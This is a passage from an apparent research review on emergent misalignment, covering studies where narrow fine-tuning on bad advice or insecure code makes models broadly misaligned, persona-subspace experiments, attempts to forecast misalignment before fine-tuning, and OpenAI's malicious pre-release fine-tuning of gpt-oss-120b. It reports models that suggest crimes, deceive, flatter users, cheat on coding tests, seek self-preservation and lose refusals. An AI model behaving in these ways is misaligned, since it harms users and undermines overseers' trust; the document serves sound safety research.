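In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples from one field at a time. Wrong advice in every field caused more broad misalignment than insecure code did. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Correct advice had no such effect. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

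Wang and colleagues then mixed good data in with the bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, however large the dataset. It isn't clear whether emergent misalignment also depends on the number of bad examples rather than their share, because Wang and colleagues always used 6,000 examples in total, so the two rose together.

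Edward Turner and colleagues built cleaner model organisms in 2025 by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. The effect also appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters, and with a rank-1 LoRA update to a single weight matrix.

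### How reliably the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences. When one began with a betrayal of trust, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it by ending the friendship after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code.

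The effect replicated in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both random seeds. Three more showed it with only one seed.

The misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 with no measurable misalignment, which then rose sharply. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. Their finding is useful to someone who tests a model while fine-tuning it, but an auditor of the base model can't control how long others will fine-tune it.

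In their experiments, the consistent cases were all models with more than 200 billion parameters. Turner's small model organisms show that size isn't essential, so the dataset must make a large difference. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suggest that the dataset's format is part of the reason. The medical, financial and sports datasets contain requests for advice, much like the test questions, but the coding dataset does not. When they changed a dataset's format but not its content, for instance by putting bad medical advice inside code functions, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

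Surface features of the training data, such as answer length, can also make corrective fine-tuning look more effective than it is. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a misaligned GPT-4o. When Rao and colleagues alternated between risky and safe financial advice, their model similarly recovered within 40 examples and then seemed immune to a second round of risky advice. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after they matched the lengths, risky advice misaligned the model again. The mismatch was in their own data, so this doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result, but it is a good reason not to assume that a quick recovery is permanent.

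### Why narrow data might have broad effects

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the kind of author the model imitates. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of author, and an author's traits tend to go together. A person who calmly gives dangerous medical advice is more likely than most to give dangerous financial advice. If the fine-tuning data look like the work of such a person, training can fit the data by making the model write more like that person in general. This would explain the result of the security-course control, because a teacher has a good reason to write insecure code.

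A second explanation, which requires no inference about an author, is that the broad changes are a side effect of optimization. The updates that improve the narrow task also change weights that affect other behavior, and these effects accumulate.

Fine-tuning may also wear away earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that were best aligned at the start lost the most alignment, which is consistent with this explanation, although they note that such models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. The OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with it, because bad advice misaligned a version of GPT-4o with no safety training about as much as the ordinary version. Loss of earlier training seems a better explanation for weakened refusals, which even harmless data can cause, than for a model that volunteers a plan to rob a bank.

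The OpenAI team looked for the supposed character inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of that activity. From 2.1 million features, the team took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data and tested each by adding its direction to the original model's activity. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the next most influential features concerned sarcasm.

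Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Both teams chose their features by comparing models before and after misalignment, so the features might describe the result of fine-tuning without having played a part in producing it. Settling this required identifying the structure before fine-tuning.

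### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured how a description of the speaker changes the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which represents each piece of text as 5,120 numbers at every layer. The model wrote an answer under a neutral instruction, then processed that answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker.

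Nadaf repeated this for many answers in medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four directions that best captured the differences in each field. These four directions span a small subspace of the 5,120-dimensional space. On a scale where 1 means identical and two random subspaces would score about 0.0008, the subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.513 on average. The model evidently represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in much the same way. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside a style subspace that Nadaf built by the same method, so writing style alone does not seem to explain the overlap.

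Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking the subspace. If h is the model's activity at some layer and the columns of P are perpendicular directions of unit length that span the subspace, the block replaces h with

h' = h − PPᵀh

which removes the part of h that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest alone. Without the block, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. With it, none were, in 2,100 answers from three training runs. Blocking a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

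The reverse experiment needed no fine-tuning. Nadaf added a multiple of the persona direction to the activity of the untouched model:

h' = h + αv

As α increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, well above the fine-tuned model's rate, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

This is strong evidence against a pure accumulation of side effects. If the harm came from many unrelated changes, blocking about four directions out of thousands should have left most of it in place. A further test was less conclusive. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad advice across four fields, which should strengthen an inference about who wrote it. The combined data raised the probability of misaligned answers by more than the sum of the increases from four separate fine-tunes, but the result reversed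 when the measure also included aligned answers. The judge rated 26.9% of the mixture's answers as misaligned, against an average of 15.4% for single fields, but this difference could be due to chance.

The block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, which is a serious drawback. Its adherence to the narrow behavior fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf measured this on the same alignment scale as the broad misalignment, so anything that improved the model's behavior generally would lower both. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between removing a tendency to misbehave and removing the ability to portray a bad character. The random subspace was also a weaker control than it seems, because it matched the persona subspace in size but not in how much of the model's normal activity passes through it.

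These results all come from one 14-billion-parameter model and one fine-tuning method. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't establish whether the structure came from pretraining. The villain stories that Vetter and colleagues found suggest that it may have.

Blocking the subspace worked much less well when the model was already misaligned. The same block, applied while the model was answering, removed only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the persona out of the finished weights, and all of them failed. After one edit, the same small injection as before brought the behavior back, and about 97% of the removed structure had re-formed in the space the edit had cleared.

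### A forecast from the first training step

Nadaf also asked whether the first update of a fine-tuning run already points toward misalignment. Such a test would appeal to auditors because they could calculate the update from the base weights and a dataset without doing the training.

The calculation uses a set of questions unrelated to the training data, each with one misaligned answer and one aligned answer written in advance. Let

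M(θ) = average log-probability of the misaligned answers − average log-probability of the aligned ones

The first step of Adam, the optimizer in this experiment, moves every weight by the same amount, up or down, whichever lowers the training loss L. Its direction is u = −sign(∇L). The forecast is then

R = ∇M(θ) · u

and a positive R means that the step makes misaligned answers relatively more likely. Nadaf calculated R separately for 75 groups of questions.

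The forecasts agreed well with later results, with R correlating at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual movement of M across groups of questions, up to 375 training steps. R was also higher for insecure code than for the same code with an educational purpose in 69% of the groups, although the difference was only about 7% of what the two had in common.

However, R would have been useless as a safety screen. On a common scale, ordinary harmless chat scored 0.0233, insecure code 0.0192, and a scrambled version of the insecure code 0.0316. An auditor relying on these scores would have rejected the chat data before the insecure code. After training, the judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of the insecure-code models' answers as misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational models, the reverse of the expected order. R seems to identify which questions have answers that are easy to shift, whatever the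 training data.

### What the base model can tell an auditor

A model trained on a lot of fiction needs some way of representing villains to predict what they say next. An auditor should therefore expect to find something like a persona subspace in almost any capable base model, so finding one would not distinguish a dangerous base model from a safe one. Testing the model's behavior wouldn't help much either. Nadaf's model, for example, gave no misaligned answers in 400 tries before fine-tuning.

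So the disposition can be present in θ while nothing in θ shows whether a particular δ will activate it. The security-course control is the clearest case, since the base model and almost all of the code were the same but the outcomes were very different. The data format, training length and random seed can also change the result, and none of them is a property of the base model.

An auditor who has the fine-tuning dataset as well as the base model can learn more. Li and colleagues took 822 questions from real chatbot conversations and used the base model's internal activity to measure how far each was from the average training example. Fine-tuned models gave their most harmful answers to the questions closest to the training data. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent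 Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise predicted alignment scores on individual questions from activity recorded before fine-tuning, even in models that had only been pretrained.

The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues used averages over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that worked best. An auditor could still use the result to decide where to look first. It also suggests that a short list of general questions is a poor test for a model fine-tuned on very different material.

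Li and colleagues see their results as a rebuttal of the persona explanation. When they instructed a model to be evil, its answers were harmful at every distance, unlike a fine-tuned model's. They also found that the direction associated with misalignment in models trained on medical advice was similar to the one in models trained on financial advice (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction) but unrelated to the one in models trained on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it worse.

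This conflicts less with Nadaf's findings than it appears to, because the three misaligned models Nadaf compared were all fine-tuned on advice datasets, where Li and colleagues also found agreement. Fine-tuning might well draw on a shared representation of bad characters without switching the whole model to one of them. But a detector built from one kind of bad data may fail on another, which is a concern for auditors who rely on a single "misalignment direction".

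The toxic persona feature can give an earlier warning than behavior does, but only after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that its activity rose when just 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on their behavioral test. Its activity also rose in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests, which also scored zero for broad misalignment but had become more deceptive.

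### How much the effects differ between fine-tunes

Most of these studies reduce misalignment to a single rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced a benchmark called EMERGE that measures eight kinds of behavior separately, using 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. If a behavior's rate is r before fine-tuning and r' after, its score is

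Δ = (r' − r) / (1 − r)

which is the fraction of the remaining room for harm that fine-tuning used up. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5. These are the scores for five of the models, averaged over the datasets:

| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 |
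| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Base models clearly differ in how easily fine-tuning misaligns them, and an auditor could use such a ranking to choose between them, but a high rank does not guarantee that a model will stay aligned. The researchers trained each combination only once, with one set of LoRA settings, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how much a second seed can change the outcome. Qwen3.8-27B's near-perfect score might result from the fine-tuning method, because the model has an unusual architecture and the LoRA updates reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral, at the other end of the table, also lost about seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes rather than signs of misalignment.

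Size didn't predict the ranking among these models, which had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depended on much larger models.

The table also shows how misleading an average can be. Gemma-4-31B looks fairly resistant overall, but its deception score is almost as high as that of Llama-3.3-70B. (Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at rates of 46% to 70%, so a high score there can come from a modest rise.)

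Domingues and colleagues also gave all 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions from Betley's original study. The single rate from those questions correlated well with the overall size of the change (0.84) but was much less informative about which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior, most often deception. The models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

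## Studies that try to predict the effects of fine-tuning

Developers usually find out what fine-tuning has done to a model by testing it afterward. Forecasting the effects before training would take fewer resources, and a forecast that needed only the base model could also cover fine-tuned versions that nobody has made yet. Researchers have tried to forecast from the base model's internal activity, the training data, and both together. So far, the useful forecasts of misalignment depend mostly on the data.

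### What the base model reveals on its own

A misaligned model gives worse answers to some questions than to others, and the base model partly determines which. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on each question before any narrow fine-tuning, then fitted a linear model to predict the alignment score of the answer after fine-tuning. They used 320 harmful requests and 1,414 ordinary user questions. On held-out questions, the linear model explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores.

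This does not forecast whether a model will become misaligned. The researchers could fit the formula only after fine-tuning, because they needed the fine-tuned model's scores. Explaining how scores vary between questions also does not predict the average score. Suppose one fine-tuned model scores 95, 90 and 85 out of 100 on three questions and another scores 45, 40 and 35. A formula could explain the differences between questions equally well for both, although only the second model is badly misaligned.

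Fine-tuning the same base model on different narrow datasets produced different scores on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the scores would have been nearly the same if the base model settled the outcome. The behavior of the pretrained-only models was a weaker guide than their activity, since their scores on these questions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the scores after fine-tuning.

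*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after instruction and safety training. But, as with Nadaf's persona subspace, finding such a direction doesn't show whether fine-tuning on a particular dataset will activate it.

### Scoring the training data

Several methods look for the examples in a harmless-looking dataset that would most weaken a model's refusals. *DataShield* (2026) divides these methods by whether they use the training loss, the gradient or the model's internal activity. A gradient method checks whether training on an example would push the weights in the same direction as training on harmful answers. The gradients come from the base model, so the result depends on the model as well as the data.

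The scores can pick out dangerous examples well. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples with the most worrying gradients raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples from the same data.

A low score is much less informative, so an auditor could use the scores to reject a dataset but not to show that one is safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that avoiding the examples with the most conflicting gradients cut the success rate of harmful requests only from 83% to 54% in one case. Even without these examples, ordinary drift during fine-tuning was enough to disrupt refusals.

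Springer and colleagues proposed a score for the whole weight change δ:

overlap = δᵀFδ

The matrix F measures how sensitive the base model's safe answers are to weight changes in each direction, and an auditor can estimate it before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues describe the overlap score as predictive, but in their experiments they took δ from models they had already fine-tuned. Under full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. It failed on 100 gradient-selected Alpaca examples, which raised a small Llama model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a 1-to-5 scale but scored about the same as harmless data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harm.

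In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied preference data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were significantly more common in the preferred answers, and presented these to the developer as things a model might learn. In Dolci, a widely used public dataset, the method flagged sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and weaker safeguards as possible effects. Models trained on Dolci did become easier to trick into answering harmful requests. The method lists possible effects for a person to review but does not estimate how likely each one is.

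### A benchmark that uses the model and the data

In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy. They cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 subtly flawed answers, such as business advice that flatters the user or financial predictions that leave out the uncertainty. Six contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two public collections of instruction data, and in ten of these, the researchers replaced 10% to 50% of the data with flawed examples.

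To check which failures emerged, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and tested them before and after with 200 multiple-choice questions per failure. Each question had one misaligned answer and three acceptable ones, and the model answered it 20 times. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose misaligned answers significantly more often after fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than the same model usually showed after learning harmless facts.

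They then tested forecasters on the five most capable models and on nine datasets, none of which they had used to build their own forecaster. This gave 426 cases, and the failure emerged in 95 of them (22%).

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

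Frontier language models did badly at predicting whether fine-tuning would cause a given failure. Chen and colleagues gave 17 of them descriptions of the model to be fine-tuned and the failure, along with 100 training examples, and asked for a probability. Their scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Models that predicted the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.45, but they were also weaker than the other forecasters.

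The researchers' own forecaster scored 0.80. It combines four signals:

- α is how often the failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs, with other models and datasets.
- γ is how coherently the new data pushes toward this failure. One language model samples 100 to 200 of the training examples and writes a short report, and another reads the report and gives a score.
- B is the highest γ that the dataset receives for any of the 16 failures.
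- b is how often the base model already chooses the misaligned answers.

With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula is

log-odds of emergence = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

For a case that is average in every respect, this gives a probability of 12%. If the dataset looks one standard deviation more corrupting, so that γ and B both rise by 1, the probability becomes 48%. If the base model is one standard deviation worse instead, it becomes 10%. (The minus sign on γ doesn't mean that corrupting data is safer. γ and B are almost the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.97, and removing γ makes no real difference to the forecasts.)

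The base model's prior behavior, b, is a very weak predictor. By itself, it scored 0.41, worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to their definition of emergence as a gain over the starting rate, since models that start higher tend to gain less. Even if this explanation is right, an auditor couldn't predict which base models fine-tuning will make worse by ranking them on their current misbehavior.

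α did much better, with a score of 0.71, but for a reason that is little help in judging a dataset. Some failures emerge far more often than others, so a forecaster can do fairly well just by knowing which failure the question is about. α is the same for every dataset, and when the researchers looked at one failure at a time, it scored exactly 0.50. Adding the two signals that come from reading the data raised the score for single failures from 0.70 to 0.79.

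Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explained. The dataset accounted for 33%, the model for 19%, and the type of failure for 8%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset and from measurement noise, so knowing how dangerous a dataset is on average and how susceptible a model is on average would still leave a lot unexplained. The forecaster can predict little of this remainder, because three of its four signals are identical for every model. Chen and colleagues describe the forecaster as mostly an estimator of how hazardous a dataset is.

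A forecaster with an AUROC of 0.80 also misses many failures. On a test set in which the failure emerged in half the cases, it classified 69.7% correctly. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of case, it would flag about 166 of the 426 original cases, and the failure would have emerged in 66 of those. It would pass the other 260, including 29 in which the failure emerged. An auditor who used it would therefore cut the failure rate among accepted cases from 22% to about 11%. That would help the auditor decide which derivatives to test first, but it is far from enough to certify that a derivative is free of the failure.

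### Multiple-choice answers and actual conduct

All of these scores are based on multiple-choice answers as a proxy for behavior in conversation, but a model that picks the flattering option from a list may not flatter a real user. To test whether the two differ, Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. On the multiple-choice test, all four models fine-tuned on the remaining examples were less misaligned than models fine-tuned on the full data, though mostly by tiny amounts.

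They then had GPT-5.5 hold conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1 and rate how concerning each version's behavior was, from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the data, and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered data. The last two averages are statistically indistinguishable. For GPT-4.1, deleting 244 examples at random gave a better multiple-choice result than deleting the ones selected using the forecasts. UltraChat contains little that would misalign a model, so even a good filter had little to remove. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that the forecasts carry over to how models behave in conversation.

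The benchmark also leaves out some of the effects that are hardest to find. Its test questions contain no deliberate triggers, so it could count a backdoored derivative as unchanged. The number lists in the *Homeopathic Learning* experiment taught a model to answer one user in German but contained no German, so a forecaster that reads the data would also have trouble predicting their effect.

### Putting the data through an untrained model

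In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict effects that reading the data can't reveal. They used datasets that make a model favor pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK, even though people and language models had removed every example visibly connected to the subject. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the datasets.

Their method runs each training example through the base model and averages the internal activity at the last piece of text. If h is this average at some layer and a is the model's activity at the same layer while it answers a test question, the method replaces a with

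a' = a + sh

where s sets the strength. The researchers then ask the altered model for its favorite animal, leader or place. No weights change, so the base model itself simulates the influence of the data. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Subject | Named before fine-tuning | Forecast | Named after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
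| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are impressively close for a method that does no training. The other two would have badly misled an auditor. The method predicted a mild preference for Reagan, but the fine-tuned model named him almost every time. For New York City, it predicted a change in the wrong direction. It also predicted that a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, would name pandas 23.2% of the time, but the actual figure was 63.4%.

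The good results may also be somewhat inflated. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried strengths between 0 and 8 and reported the best result as the forecast, but someone working before training wouldn't know which strength was best.

Averaging also discards information about the amount of data. At a strength of 1, the Reagan forecast was 15.6% with four training examples and 16.6% with 256. Real fine-tuning on four examples would presumably have much less effect than fine-tuning on the full 8,747, but the forecast cannot account for this difference or for the length of training.

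The method takes about 20% of the computing time of fine-tuning. For a developer with hundreds of candidate datasets, that is a substantial saving.

### How training one trait changes others

Fine-tuning a model on one trait often changes others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured this effect for 24 traits, from agreeableness to power-seeking. They fine-tuned three models on 50 sample answers for each trait, then had a language model score the fine-tuned models on all the other traits.

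Some of the effects on untrained traits would be hard to guess. Training all three models to be cooperative made them more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience made them more concerned with self-preservation. A reviewer looking for dangerous data would have little reason to reject examples of cooperation.

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of predicting these effects. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the observed spillover, where 1 means the method put all the effects in the right order and 0 means its order was unrelated to the observed one.

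| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Judgment of Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral data | 0.34 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |

The best prediction method runs the actual fine-tuning on a different model. Similarly, Chen and colleagues raised language models' prediction AUROC from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76 by showing them the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data. Results from one model evidently carry over to others well enough to be useful, but getting them requires the dataset and some fine-tuning.

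The result for instructions is more encouraging for an auditor who has only the base model, because the auditor can tell a model to be cooperative and observe what else changes without fine-tuning or a dataset. However, the auditor needs to know which trait whoever fine-tunes the model will train, and the correlation is too low to rule out any particular side effect.

The third row shows that much of the spillover depended little on the trait being trained. Qwen3.5-9B tended to change in the same ways whatever it learned, becoming more likely to claim sentience, less caring toward the user and less likely to refuse harmful requests. Across the 24 traits, these typical changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between Qwen3.5-9B and its pretrained-only version. This fits the idea that fine-tuning weakens the effects of earlier training. If other models behave the same way, an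 auditor could compare a model with its pretrained-only version to roughly predict how an unknown fine-tune will change it.

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once and used very small datasets. The sample answers for one trait may also have contained traces of others, so some of the spillover could come from those answers rather than from how models generalize.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects from the base model's internal activity. They fine-tuned four pretrained-only models on one value at a time, using 66 values from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. They then tested each fine-tuned model on situations that force a choice between two values. For some of their forecasts, they had the base model write answers that supported or opposed a value, and used the difference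 in internal activity between the two as a direction for that value. They expected training on one value to strengthen others with similar directions.

The best forecasts of this kind had a correlation of 0.45 with the observed effects, compared with 0.05 for forecasts based on how similar the written descriptions of the values were. Any method based on similarity is limited to a correlation of about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty might affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. A list of the values that a modifier plans to train is therefore nearly useless for predicting these effects until someone measures how the model represents those values.

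The four base models represented the values in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their maps of which values are alike. A map from one model can therefore help researchers study another. For the same reason, the maps are of little use to an auditor deciding which of two base models is safer to build on.

### From conduct on one subject to conduct on another

The most regular pattern appears in Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the behavior appeared there and on other subjects. Let p be the rate on the training subject and q the rate on another subject. Across models and training settings, the results lay close to a line of the form

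Φ⁻¹(q) = m + kΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With invented values of m = −0.5 and k = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the other would rise to 61%.

When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four of the five models and used it to predict the fifth's results, it typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. These are strong results, but p is the rate after fine-tuning. An auditor of the base model therefore can't use the line to predict p, though someone testing a finished derivative can use it to extend the test to subjects they didn't cover.

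The slope also depends on which layers the modifier trains. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself projects, k was 0.63 when only the first three layers changed and 0.37 when only the last three did. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so the bad behavior declined on other subjects only because the models had learned less of it on the training subject. This is hard to reconcile with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that stopping early can prevent emergent misalignment with little loss of performance on the training task. However, they trained on insecure code rather than advice and may have found an exception.

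### Why identical fine-tuning runs can end differently

Fine-tuning involves chance, so even someone who knows the model, the data and every setting can't predict its effects with certainty. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a range of harmfulness scores for five models fine-tuned in similar ways on Alpaca, so no single number could be the right forecast for all five.

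Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, put this problem in mathematical form. If a forecaster watches the first part of a training run, costing t units of computation, the best achievable squared error is

error(t) = intrinsic limit + V(t)

The intrinsic limit would remain even if the forecaster saw the whole run. V(t) is the uncertainty about how the rest of the run will go. Under standard assumptions about training, V(t) eventually shrinks no faster than K/tʳ, where K and r depend on the task. If r is 0.5, halving V(t) takes at least four times as much computation. No forecaster can therefore remove all the uncertainty with little computation.

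Their theory concerns task performance, which is also where practical forecasting is more advanced. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combined statistics about a dataset with measurements from a short trial run, and predicted performance better than earlier methods across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one Qwen model. Misalignment may be harder to forecast this way, because it appeared late in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs and a short trial could miss it.

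### Forecasts for an unknown modifier

A company that runs a fine-tuning service has the base model, the customer's dataset and the training settings, so it can use nearly all of these methods. An auditor of published weights has only the base model. Without the dataset, the auditor cannot obtain γ and B for the forecaster that Chen and colleagues built, score individual training examples, or run the same fine-tuning on another model first. The auditor also cannot use the method of Wang, Xu and colleagues, which needs the dataset to compute an average.

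The auditor can still estimate which failures are generally most common after fine-tuning, and which way a model tends to drift. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a forecaster with only α and b scored 0.74 without seeing the fine-tuning data. But its forecast for a given model and failure is the same whether the modifier plans to use correct geography facts or fabricated medical statistics. Developers can also fine-tune the model themselves on datasets they expect others to use, and measure the results.

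Neither approach covers malicious fine-tuners, who can check beforehand that their data look harmless. Chen and colleagues built their flawed datasets similarly, keeping only the answers that a GPT-5 safety monitor did not flag.

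## Tests that fine-tune a base model before release

Forecasts made from the base weights are unreliable, so a developer may learn more about how dangerous a model's derivatives could become by making some of those derivatives. The developer fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, tries to produce the most dangerous version possible, and tests that version instead of the original. For a model with open weights, these tests have to happen before publication. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI could withdraw an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but nobody can withdraw the existing copies of a model whose weights have been published.

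### The adversary OpenAI imagined

The best-documented test of this kind used gpt-oss-120b, a 117-billion-parameter model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made malicious versions of the model before release and kept those versions private.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an adversary who had technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous compared with the cost of training gpt-oss-120b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $6 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour.

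To remove refusals, the team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without much effect on its general ability. To increase dangerous capabilities, they trained one version further on biology and web browsing and another on cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was far from the danger threshold and a little fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that.

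OpenAI calls the threshold "High", which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To see how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms, Wallace and colleagues compared their malicious versions of it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. To see what releasing gpt-oss would add, they compared the same versions with three models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

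### Results and the release decision

One set of long-form questions covers the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so an auditor who tested only that model would have recorded the best possible safety score. The fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

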